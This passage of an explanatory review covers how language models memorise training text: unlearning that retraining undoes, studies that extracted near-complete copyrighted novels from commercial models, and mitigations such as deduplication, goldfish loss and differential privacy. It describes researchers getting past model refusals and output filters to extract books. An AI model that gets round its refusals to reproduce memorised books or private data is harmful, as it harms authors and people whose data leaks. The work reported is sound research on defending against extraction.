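*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) showed that this is a practical problem. The researchers used unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking from two small open models, then briefly trained the models on harmless public text. For a model unlearned with gradient ascent, the average quality score of its answers to hazardous questions rose from 1.27 to 6.2. In another experiment, they retrained the model on only part of the deleted text, and it produced keywords that occurred only in the rest.

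The result from the divided text is more important. A model that recovers material it has just been retrained on may have learned it again from scratch, but it could not have learned the half left out of retraining that way. Still, keywords are weaker evidence than long passages, because a model can sometimes guess a name or term from its context.

A later study, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), compared several ways of recovering the deleted material. Yi-6B, a small open model, scored 78.9 on this material before gradient ascent and 0.00 afterwards. The researchers then tried five methods:

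| Method | Score on the deleted material |
|---|---|
| Storing the weights less precisely | 0.00 |
| Giving five examples in the prompt | 0.01 |
| Prompts designed to extract the material | 0.03 |
| Jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training | 0.03 |
| Retraining | 78.21 |

Retraining restored almost all of this model's score and brought its internal activity on the material nearly back to its original state. Unlearning had moved that activity by 31.66 on one measure of distance, and after retraining it was only 1.04 away from that state. Anyone who tested the model only with prompts before retraining would have concluded that the material was gone.

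The internal activity returned, which suggests that unlearning had suppressed the material without erasing it, though a model that relearned the material might end up in a similar state. The high score therefore needs support from tests whose retraining data excludes the deleted material, such as the one with the divided text. The books study meets this condition more fully, because its models reproduced long passages from books that were nowhere in the fine-tuning data.

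These experiments used small models and mostly measured answers and keywords rather than verbatim passages. They also concentrated on gradient-based methods, so a different method might delete text more thoroughly. But they show that a model can fail to produce the material on every test prompt and still produce it after a short round of training, so a developer who used gradient ascent to remove a novel would have no good reason to assume it was gone.

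### How developers can respond

A company that hosts its own model could restrict fine-tuning to customers it has checked, or stop offering it. This would keep out most casual attackers, but also many small businesses and outside researchers. Checks would do less to prevent accidental copying, because a customer who means no harm would pass any reasonable one. Liu and colleagues point out that a customer who trains a model to imitate an author's style may get that author's published sentences without knowing it.

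Screening the training data is also less useful here than against other attacks. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) describes attacks meant to break down a model's safety training so that it will answer harmful questions. A company can look for harmful examples in the data, although even there Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which harmless data also weakened safety training. Woolf's novels contain nothing for such a screen to find. A company could refuse all data that looks like fiction, but then it could not serve writers.

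The company could instead test each fine-tuned model before releasing it to the customer. It could prompt the model with summaries of well-known books and withhold it if the outputs matched long passages of the originals. This would probably have caught the models in the study, because the effect was so large for popular books. Testing every book would be expensive; to save money, the researchers ran the full test on only one unmodified model. Testing a sample of bestsellers would be much cheaper, but it would miss less popular works and the personal information that Nasr and colleagues extracted.

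An output filter may be the most practical safeguard, because it keeps working after the weights have changed. In this study, Google's filter often blocked the fine-tuned Gemini's answers and returned the title of the book it had detected. This is probably one reason why the longest passage Gemini produced from *The Hunger Games* was 76 words, compared with 467 for GPT-4o and 305 for DeepSeek. But the filter also detected *Sapiens*, and Gemini still reproduced 85 per cent of that book and 445 consecutive words of it. With 100 outputs for every excerpt, even a filter that catches most copies can let a lot of text through.

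Developers can also reply that the study is unrealistic. The researchers already had the books, used them to write detailed summaries, and collected about 30,000 outputs for each book. Anyone with the books could read them instead. This is a fair objection to treating the results as a new form of piracy, and it means the study comes closer to measuring discoverable memorisation than to showing what an attacker without the books could extract. It is less convincing as a defence of the model, because the method could only work if the passages were in the weights, and users of writing assistants routinely supply plot descriptions.

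The objection may matter in court. Liu and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, note that US judges accepted the training of Anthropic's and Meta's models on books as fair use in two 2025 cases. They also note that nobody in those cases had shown that the models' outputs reproduced the books. They argue that such rulings could become harder to defend if the safeguards against copying prove inadequate. A developer might answer that a customer who fine-tunes a model and samples it thousands of times is responsible for the result.

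All these safeguards work only if the company runs the model itself. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.1 405B are free to download, so anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune them without permission and use them without a filter. If their developers later release versions with less memorised text, the old copies will still contain the text that was removed.

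## Whole books recovered from deployed models

The fine-tuning attacks changed a model's weights before extracting text from it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models as sold, without changing their weights. They gave each model the opening words of a novel and asked it to continue. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced more than two thirds of it, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced part of the first chapter.

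The researchers ran these experiments between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They tested eleven books still in copyright in the United States and two that were not, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*.

### From an opening line to a book

The first of the procedure's two phases checks whether a book is worth pursuing. The researchers show the model the beginning of the book's first sentence or two and hold back the rest. The model passes if its reply reproduces an unbroken run of words covering at least 60 per cent of the held-back text. A pass does not count as extraction, because famous first lines appear all over the web and a model could know one without having memorised the book.

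Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request to continue the text. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers had to bypass their refusals before continuing.

In the second phase, the researchers repeatedly ask the model to continue, giving it only the opening words and its own earlier replies. The loop stops when the model refuses, its reply marks the end of the book, or the number of requests reaches a limit. For the first Harry Potter book, the loop ran for 480 requests with Claude, 171 with Gemini, 52 with Grok and 31 with GPT-4.1.

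The prompt is very unlikely to have supplied the text, because it was a sentence or so long and the text was a whole novel.

### How to measure near-verbatim recall

Comparing a 78,000-word output with a book is harder than comparing 50 tokens. One wrong word would make an exact comparison fail, but counting every short match would treat phrases that occur in any novel as memorised. Ahmed and colleagues therefore join exact matches that lie close together and discard any passages that are still short.

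A program first finds the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then searches the text on either side of it in the same way. This produces a list of exact matches in the order of the book. The program joins neighbouring matches if no more than two words separate them in either text, and drops anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining pieces across gaps of up to ten words and drops anything shorter than 100. Both times, the gap must be about the same length in the two texts, so that the program doesn't join unrelated passages. If $m$ is the number of matching words left and $|B|$ is the number of words in the book, then

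$$\text{near-verbatim recall}=\frac{m}{|B|}$$

Suppose a book has 1,000 words, and the output matches words 1 to 60, 62 to 100, 107 to 146, 500 to 579 and 800 to 814, with gaps the same length in the output as in the book. The first two matches are one word apart, so they are merged into a piece with 99 matching words. The last match has only 15 words, so it is discarded. In the second round, the 99-word piece is merged with the 40-word match six words after it, which makes 139. The 80-word match is too short to count on its own and has no other match close enough to merge with. The model has reproduced 234 words exactly, but only 139 of them count, so its recall is 13.9 per cent.

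The measure allows small copying errors but counts only long passages. That 80-word match would have passed the 50-token test that Nasr and colleagues used on ChatGPT, but it does not count here. The measure also misses passages that the model writes in the wrong order. It is far stricter than the coverage measure in the fine-tuning study, which added up short matches from many outputs. A recall of 90 per cent means one long session with the model produced most of the book in order.

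### What came out

These are the results for seven of the thirteen books:

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 95.8% | 76.8% | 70.3% | 4.0% |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
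| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | failed the first phase |

The first row contains the paper's headline figures. The figures in the paper's detailed results are slightly lower for the same book (92.3, 74.0, 69.0 and 3.9 per cent). The paper does not explain the difference, which is too small to affect any conclusion here.

Claude also reproduced more than 94 per cent of both *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The copies were imperfect, since the *Gatsby* output repeats some long stretches of the novel. Gemini's longest near-verbatim passage from the first Harry Potter book was 9,070 words, about a ninth of the novel, and Claude's was 6,658. The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT produced much shorter passages.

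Most attempts recovered much less. Of the 45 runs that reached the second phase and appear in the detailed results, 34 had a recall of 10 per cent or lower. Eight of the other eleven were runs on Claude. On books other than the first Harry Potter, Gemini never exceeded 10 per cent and Grok did so only once, with 14.8 per cent of *Gatsby*. The first-row figures for those two models are therefore exceptional, and are not evidence that either would recite most of any given popular novel.

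The figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorised, because the researchers used different settings for each model, chosen to recover as much text as possible, and mostly report the best run. They tuned Gemini's settings on the first Harry Potter book and used the same settings for the other books, although different settings would have recovered more of *Gatsby*. The reported Gemini run on Harry Potter cost $2.44, but all their Gemini runs on that book together cost $171.26.

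The Claude run cost about $120, mostly because the model had to reprocess its own output. Each request sends the whole conversation again, so over $n$ requests that each add $k$ tokens, the model processes roughly $kn^2/2$ tokens. With 480 replies averaging 245 tokens, that is about 28 million, close to the 29 million that the researchers recorded for 118,000 tokens of output. They acknowledge that nobody would pirate a novel this way. The cost discourages casual copying, but it doesn't change what the run showed about the weights.

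### Memorisation differs by book and by model

Ahmed and colleagues took most of their books from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025), which measured how well models that anyone can download had memorised 200 books. Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few famous ones almost completely. From a short prompt, it generated the whole of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word, and did so every time. This required beam search, a method that follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The commercial services that Ahmed and colleagues tested don't offer beam search.

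The new study therefore shows what commercial models do with books that another model had memorised unusually well. It provides almost no evidence about ordinary novels, and even among the selected books, how much one model has memorised is a poor predictor of how much another will reproduce. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*, yet none of the four commercial models produced even 1 per cent of it. Some of that difference may come from the method, because researchers can measure Llama's probability for each passage separately, whereas a commercial model had to generate the book in order from the first line.

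### What a low figure can hide

Recall is the share of the whole book that the output matches, so it is low both when a model stops early and when it writes a lot of other text. Comparing the number of matching words with the length of the output separates the two cases.

| Model and book | Words the model wrote | Share of those words that match the book | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *The Hobbit* | 5,721 | 86% | 5.2% |
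| GPT-4.1, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 4,315 | 74% | 4.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Beloved* | 101,813 | 2% | 2.0% |
| Grok 3, *A Game of Thrones* | 251,025 | 1% | 1.3% |

Gemini wrote very little in response to *The Hobbit*, but most of what it wrote matched Tolkien's text. Google's filter against reciting copyrighted text had interrupted Gemini in earlier trials and may have cut these replies short too, though the paper does not establish the cause for this book. GPT-4.1 stopped because it refused to continue. Neither result suggests that the model had run out of memorised text.

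Claude and Grok, on the other hand, kept writing but departed from the book's text. The researchers often saw a model reproduce part of the first chapter and then continue with the same characters and plot in different words. From then on, the model predicts what should follow its own sentences, which may differ from what follows in the book. It may still have memorised chapter ten, but the procedure never gives it the beginning of that chapter. All these figures are therefore lower limits, and the models could have memorised much more.

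### The evidence that the text was memorised

None of the four companies publishes its training data, so the researchers had to infer that the models had trained on the books. As a control, they used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel by Gareth Brown released digitally on 31 July 2025. The latest training cutoff among the four models was January 2025. All four models failed the first phase on this book.

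That result was expected, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. All four models also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in the pirated Books3 collection, so a failure does not show that a model never trained on a book. The control also never reached the second phase, so the experiment did not test whether the recall measure might wrongly credit a model with long passages of a book it was not trained on.

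The length of the passages is a much better argument, because no model could produce thousands of consecutive words of a particular novel just by imitating its author's style. By contrast, GPT-4.1 wrote a version of the opening of *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters, the cold forest and the pale figure coming out of the trees. The researchers searched the book for the wording of two samples of this text, did not find it, and counted neither as extraction. The measure can therefore distinguish retelling a story from reproducing its text.

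### Extraction without divergence

The models did not have to diverge to produce any of this text. Gemini and Grok followed the user's request to continue a book. Claude and GPT-4.1 are slightly less clear cases, because getting a model past a refusal, like divergence, takes it outside its trained behaviour. But they too wrote the text that the user requested.

The prompts contained no long run of one word, so neither a filter for repeated tokens nor a repair like the one for Llama 2 would have prevented these leaks. Even a complete cure for divergence would not have stopped them, but removing the books from the weights would have.

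The results also show that a test based on a single attack can mislead. Google's repeated-token test extracted little from the Gemini 2.5 family, so a developer relying on it would hardly expect one of those models to reproduce three quarters of a novel. Google's 50-and-50 test might also miss the problem, because it estimates an average over the whole training set, and one completely memorised book barely changes that average.

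In 2023, asking ChatGPT to continue a text worked badly as a way to extract memorised text. Ahmed and colleagues were surprised that the same kind of request was enough for Gemini and Grok. Newer models may be better at following instructions, including an instruction to continue a text exactly. If so, improvements that make a model more useful could also expose memorised text that an older chat model would not have produced, although nobody has tested this explanation.

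### How far refusals helped

GPT-4.1 is the best evidence in the study that safeguards can limit extraction. After about 3,200 words of Harry Potter, it produced a message that the first chapter had ended, followed by a refusal to continue. Extraction ended in a similar way for every other book it began, so the main experiments never got beyond a first chapter. This is effective protection against someone trying to read the novel without paying.

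The researchers recovered more of the text when they started afresh at the beginning of each chapter and persisted after refusals. GPT-4.1 sometimes complied with a request it had refused a few minutes earlier. All the GPT-4.1 experiments on the first Harry Potter book cost at most $22.36, compared with $1.37 for the main run. The refusals thus made extraction slower and around sixteen times as expensive, but still cheap. This version of the attack gave the model the first sentence of every chapter, so the attacker needed to have the book.

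The protection also depended on how the user reached the model. In an early trial through ChatGPT's website, the researchers extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they could not reliably do through OpenAI's API. A developer who tests safeguards on only one route may not notice that the other is weaker.

Safeguards played a smaller part with the other models. Grok refused only once, on the 24th request for more of *1984*, and offered to continue the story in a way that respected the original. The researchers found settings for Claude that avoided further refusals once the first phase had succeeded.

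The researchers reported their findings to all four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days, as Nasr and colleagues had done. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, though the paper does not connect this with the disclosure. When the period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. A request to continue a text is much harder to block than a repeated string, because novelists and editors make such requests all the time, mostly for their own writing.

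### Whether stored text is a copy

If a model holds a novel but usually refuses to recite it, its weights may or may not legally count as a copy. A Munich court ruled on this question in November 2025, in a case about song lyrics that GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, brought against OpenAI. The court held that memorising the lyrics in the model was an act of reproduction, separate from displaying them to a user (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, 2025). OpenAI has appealed, and the litigation tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The company maintains that its models store no copies that anyone could simply retrieve (Deutschlandfunk, *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten von Reinhard Mey*, 2026). In July 2026 the same Munich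 chamber reached a similar conclusion about Suno, a music generator, but an English court had decided the other way in 2025 about Stable Diffusion, an image model.

American courts have not yet decided the question. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect them to find a copy in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, but he and Cooper call this outcome unsatisfying as policy. A safeguard could then affect the legal status of text that remains in the weights. The first Harry Potter book might count as a copy in Gemini, which reproduced it on request, but not in GPT-4.1, which had to be pressed for each chapter. The Munich ruling on lyrics does not settle that second case, because a user could get the lyrics just by asking ChatGPT for them, as Mondaq's *The Historic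 Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains.

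## Why models memorise text, and training methods that reduce it

Filters, refusals and the repair to Llama 2 all leave the memorised text in the weights, so developers who want a model to memorise less have to change how they train it. The changes likely to work depend on why training stores some passages word for word and most others hardly at all.

### What the training objective rewards

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts a passage. For most text, the model can lower its loss by learning patterns that also help it predict other text, such as grammar or the usual order of steps in a recipe. Some text, such as a stranger's phone number, has no such patterns. From general knowledge alone, the model can give each digit a probability of about one in ten, so a ten-digit number has a loss of about 23 ($10\ln 10$). The model can lower this loss only by storing the number.

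It can't store everything, because all the passages share the same weights, and a change that improves the fit to one passage may worsen the fit to another. Suppose passage $x$ occurs $c_x$ times in the training data, and $L_x(\theta)$ is the loss on one copy. Training then tries to minimise

$$\sum_x c_x\,L_x(\theta)$$

Memorising a passage that appears 1,000 times in the training data lowers the total training loss 1,000 times as much as memorising an equally unpredictable passage that appears once. We would therefore expect models to memorise repeated text more readily, and to memorise more of it if they have more weights or train on the same data several times.

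### Copies, model size and repeated passes

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested how memorisation varies with model size and with how often a passage is repeated in the training data. They used the GPT-Neo models, which have from 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on The Pile. A random sample would have contained very few heavily repeated passages, so they drew 1,000 passages from each level of repetition, up to about 900 copies. They gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced those 50 exactly.

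Memorisation rose steadily with the logarithm of both model size and the number of times a passage appeared in the training data. Each tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points to the share of passages completed. Larger models also guess better, so the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent. These percentages are high because the sample contained so much repeated text. From a random sample, the researchers estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1 per cent of The Pile.

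In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) ran the 50-and-50 test on two open models, Comma and OLMo 3, with 1,000 training passages for each, but sampled ten continuations per passage instead of using greedy decoding. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on openly licensed text, while OLMo 3 has 32 billion and was trained mostly on web pages. The table gives the share of continuations that matched, with the number of passages in brackets.

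| Copies in the training data | Comma | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% (938) | 0.2% (86) |
| 2 to 9 | 1.1% (36) | 0.9% (703) |
| 10 or more | 48.5% (26) | 2.8% (211) |

The 26 most repeated passages produced well over half of all Comma's exact completions. With so few passages, a different sample could easily have given a figure much higher or lower than 48.5 per cent. OLMo 3's figure, based on many more repeated passages, rises far less with repetition, although OLMo 3 is the larger model. The number of copies is therefore a good predictor of which passages a given model will have memorised, but a much weaker one of how two models trained on different data will compare.

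Researchers have measured the effect of repeated passes less carefully. Nasr and colleagues found that models trained for longer tended to memorise more. When prompted with random fragments, LLaMA 7B, which Meta trained for longer than was efficient for its size, produced three times as much memorised text as the undertrained OPT 6.7B. However, the two models trained on different data, and longer training need not mean more passes over the same text. Comma's figures also partly reflect repeated passes. The model trained for 2 trillion tokens on a collection of about 464 billion, so it went over a passage that appeared only once in the collection about four times on average.

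Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) provide much clearer evidence in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*. They trained Llama 2 7B for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles, and it memorised 84 of them word for word. Developers would not normally train a model this way, but the experiment shows that repeated passes alone can make a model memorise ordinary prose.

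### When memorisation happens

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) followed memorised text through the training of the Pythia models, whose developers published the training data and many intermediate versions. The study compared sequences that a model had memorised by the end of training with others that it had not, and separated sequences with up to five copies in the data from those with more. A sequence counted as memorised if the model could continue its first 32 tokens with the next 32.

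By step 10,000, early in training, Pythia 1B correctly predicted more than 80 per cent of the tokens in the memorised sequences, almost twice its rate for the other sequences. Its score on a basic grammar test levelled off at about the same time. The researchers conclude that much of the memorisation happens very early, while the model is learning basic grammar or even before.

This result may overstate how early memorisation happens. For sequences with five or fewer copies, the memorised group already had a lower loss than its comparison group after 1,000 steps, less than 1 per cent of training. If the copies were spread evenly through training, a sequence with five of them had less than a one in twenty chance of having appeared by then. The model can't have memorised text it had not yet been trained on, so the early gap probably means that these sequences were easier to predict to begin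 with. Each group also had only 32 sequences.

To explain why repetition matters, Eichin and colleagues estimated whether training on other text would push the weights towards or away from reproducing each sequence. They used simulated updates because the actual ones were not available. For memorised sequences with many copies, other text pushed the weights away, so the model would gradually have forgotten those sequences without further copies. For memorised sequences with few copies, other text had little effect either way. On this account, removing duplicates helps partly by letting the model forget, but it would do less about rare sequences that a model retains without seeing them again.

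They also set a very small number of Pythia 1B's weights to zero. The model then no longer completed the memorised sequences, and its predictions of other text became only slightly worse. This method may delete memorised text from a finished model, but they did not retrain the altered model, so the text might return after a short round of fine-tuning, as it did in the unlearning experiments.

### Whether a good model has to memorise

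Theory suggests that a developer can't remove all memorisation without making the model worse. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman considered data in which many kinds of example are rare. Suppose a program learns to name birds from 10,000 photographs, and 500 of the species appear only once. The program can't distinguish an odd photograph that shows a rare species from one that is mislabelled. Learning a wrong label does little harm, because a similar photograph will probably never appear again, but ignoring a correct one means misnaming that species whenever it appears. If each of the 500 species makes up one in 10,000 future photographs, ignoring them all adds 5 percentage points to the error rate. The program therefore does best by memorising the label of every odd photograph, even though some of the labels are wrong.

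The argument depends on how common rare cases are in total. If the 500 species together made up only one in 10,000 future photographs, the program could ignore them and lose almost no accuracy. Language probably has many rare cases that matter, such as minor historical figures and little-used programming functions, and a model that could not learn anything from a single page would be much less accurate about them.

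But Feldman's argument concerns labels, which contain much less information than passages of text. A model can learn from one web page that a certain village has a Norman church without being able to recite the page. Much of the text that models memorise verbatim is also not rare, unlike the single photograph in Feldman's argument. If a software licence appears 5,000 times in the training data, deleting 4,999 copies removes no information. The argument applies to exact wording only where the wording is itself the information, as in a poem, a statute or a phone number. A developer may want a model to recite poems and statutes but not phone numbers, and the training objective does not distinguish between them.

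### Removing duplicates

The simplest remedy is to delete repeated text before training. Developers can remove whole documents that nearly match others, or delete repeated strings of, say, 50 tokens. Deduplication takes computing time, but it saves the time that would be spent training on the same text again. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* introduced the models described next.

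Carlini and colleagues compared three models of 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on a collection of web pages and two on deduplicated versions of it. Of the passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original collection, the first model had memorised 3.6 per cent and the model trained without repeated strings 1.2 per cent. Deduplication made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies. The researchers suggest that some copies always survive because any method that can process hundreds of gigabytes will miss some, and because a duplicate can reasonably be defined in more than one way. Hans and colleagues give the example of a news article that many websites reprint, each with its own headline, advertisements and footer.

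Deduplication helped even less with the Pythia models. Their developers trained one set on The Pile and another on a deduplicated version. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each model with random prompts. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the memorised share of output rose from 0.453 to 0.578 per cent with deduplication, while the estimated total of memorised 50-token sequences fell only from 4.37 million to 4.15 million. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 0.548 to 0.596 per cent, and the estimated total stayed at 6.76 million.

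The estimated totals are unreliable, since the same method gave far too low a figure for GPT-Neo 6B. The number of different sequences the researchers extracted is firmer evidence, and it was also slightly higher for the deduplicated models at both sizes. This is probably partly because Pythia's developers trained both sets of models for the same number of tokens. The deduplicated data was smaller, so training went through it about one and a half times instead of once, which repeated every remaining passage more often. Deleting duplicate documents also leaves repeated text inside documents that otherwise differ, such as a licence notice at the top of thousands of unrelated programs.

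These results are consistent with the threefold reduction because the two teams measured different things. Carlini and colleagues looked at passages that had been repeated in the original data and found that the model completed fewer of them. Nasr and colleagues looked for any training text, and a model that memorises less of one passage may memorise more of another. So deduplication is a good way to protect a particular text that occurs a few dozen times, provided the developer doesn't use the freed compute to train on everything else again. It can't help with text that occurs only once, some of which Comma also reproduced.

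### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Hans and colleagues proposed a change to the training objective that they call the goldfish loss. The model reads each passage as usual, but a fraction of the tokens, typically one in three or four, do not count towards the loss:

$$L_{\text{goldfish}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}G_i\,\log P_\theta(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

$G_i$ is 0 for a token the loss omits and 1 for a token it includes, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens included. The model still uses an omitted token when it predicts later ones, but it never learns to produce that token at that point. When it later generates the passage, it has to predict the omitted token from general patterns it has learned, and a wrong prediction usually makes the text that follows differ from the original.

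This works only if the loss omits the same tokens every time the passage appears. If it omitted a random quarter of the tokens each time, then after ten copies the chance that a particular token had been omitted every time would be about one in a million, and the model could learn the whole passage. Hans and colleagues therefore use a fixed formula that turns the preceding 13 tokens into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss omits the next token if that number is below a quarter. Copies of the same text then have the same gaps wherever they appear. A much shorter context would stop the model from learning useful phrases. With seven tokens, for example, it might never learn to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" with "Power".

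The researchers illustrate the effect with a model that predicts each memorised token with a probability of 0.999 and each omitted token with a probability of 0.95. After ordinary training, it would reproduce a 256-token passage 77 per cent of the time. If the loss omits one token in three, this falls to about 1 per cent. The protection is weaker for shorter text, and the model would still reproduce a 50-token passage 41 per cent of the time. It also depends on how hard the omitted tokens are to predict, so it should be strong for an unusual novel and weak for legal boilerplate.

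In the experiment with 100 Wikipedia articles, the ordinary model memorised 84, while a model trained with the goldfish loss memorised none. The conditions were extreme, however, and these figures count only exact copies. When matching words separated by other text were also counted, the sequences that the goldfish model's output shared with the articles were about twice as long as those for a model that had never seen the articles. Hans and colleagues then trained models of about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, which included 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. When the loss omitted one token in three or four, the models' scores on these passages mostly overlapped with those of a model that had never trained on them.

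Later tests used larger models. *Apertus* (2025) describes two open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose developers inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, into the training data up to 128 times. Given the beginnings of these passages, the models wrote continuations that were on average no closer to the originals than to unrelated Gutenberg texts. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes continued training of 70- and 405-billion-parameter models on Wikipedia, with half the tokens omitted from the training objective. Exact matches fell to about the level of text that the models had not trained on, with a small rise for the larger model. The researchers attribute the rise to Wikipedia text that the larger model had memorised during its original training, when every token counted, and that the later change of objective did not remove.

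The method requires extra training. If one in four tokens is omitted, a model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion, which is a third more. With this extra training, the model predicted ordinary text as well as a normal model, and Hans and colleagues found no consistent difference on standard benchmarks. A third more computing is a large expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run, but the company could apply the method only to sources it considers risky, such as books or personal web pages.

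The goldfish loss seems least suited to protecting short private details. If it omits a quarter of the tokens, about one in 18 ten-token phone numbers will have no token omitted. Repetition makes this worse when the surrounding text varies, because the preceding 13 tokens determine whether a token is omitted. If a number follows different wording on three web pages, the loss omits different tokens on each. The chance that it omits a particular token on all three is one in 64, so every token would count at least once in about 85 per cent of such numbers. Hans and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicates with different omitted tokens could leak, and they offer no guarantee against a determined attacker. When they tried beam search, models trained with one token in three omitted still resisted extraction, but extraction became easier as fewer tokens were omitted.

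### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these methods that comes with a proof. It requires that a training procedure behave almost the same whether or not any one record is in the data. Let $M$ be the procedure, which involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

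$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much one record can multiply the probability of any result, and $\delta$ is a small extra allowance. The limit holds whatever people later do with the model, including using prompts that nobody has invented yet or fine-tuning it on other text, as long as they don't use the record again.

To achieve this, developers change how training uses each example. In ordinary training, a batch of examples determines each update to the weights, and one unusual example can pull the update strongly in its own direction. The private version shortens any example's gradient $g_i$ that is longer than a fixed length $C$, adds random noise to the sum, and divides by the batch size $B$:

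$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\text{noise}\right)$$

Each example can contribute at most $C$ to the sum, and the noise is large enough to hide most of that contribution. But when thousands of examples push the sum in the same direction because they follow the same rule of grammar, their combined contribution is far larger than the noise.

The noise matters less in a larger batch, so private training needs very large ones. Google trained *VaultGemma*, a model with a billion parameters, on batches of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, or roughly 530 million tokens per update. Pythia's batches contained about 2 million tokens. To make such large batches practical, Google's researchers used shorter sequences than they otherwise would have. They called VaultGemma the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the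 start, but it is far smaller than the commercial models that reproduced books.

### What ten copies do to the guarantee

VaultGemma's guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, with $\varepsilon\le 2$ and $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$. The guarantee covers the whole training run, so training on the same sequence several times does not weaken it. But if the same text occurs in two sequences, they count as two records, each protected separately.

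Suppose that a model trained without a certain passage would produce it in response to some prompt with a probability of one in a billion. Adding one sequence that contains the passage can multiply this by at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. A second can multiply the result by another 7.4, and so on. If $P_0$ is the original probability, then after $k$ copies the probability is at most

$$e^{k\varepsilon}P_0+\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

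For VaultGemma's values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the limits are:

| Sequences that contain the passage | Highest probability the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 | 1 in 133 million |
| 3 | 1 in 2.4 million |
| 7 | 1 in 820 |
| 10 | about 1 in 2 |

The guarantee all but rules out a leak of text that appears once in the training data, but it rules out almost nothing when there are ten copies. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and copies on other web pages would add to that. Information about one person or book can also be spread across many records. Someone's address may appear on a dozen pages, and a novel fills well over a hundred sequences. The guarantee limits what the model can learn from each sequence, but doesn't directly limit what it learns from the whole novel.

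These are upper limits, and the real probabilities may be far lower. Google's test found no memorisation in VaultGemma, even when it allowed errors in up to 10 per cent of the tokens. If Google's data resembled Comma's, where 26 of 1,000 random passages had ten or more copies, the million samples in the test would have included about 26,000 such passages. Carlini and colleagues call differential privacy ineffective for highly duplicated text. That is true of the guarantee, but VaultGemma may have memorised less of this text than the guarantee allowed. Deduplicating first is still sensible, because the guarantee is stronger for text with fewer copies.

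### What privacy costs

VaultGemma is much less capable than an ordinary model of its size. Google compared it with Gemma 3 1B, which it trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
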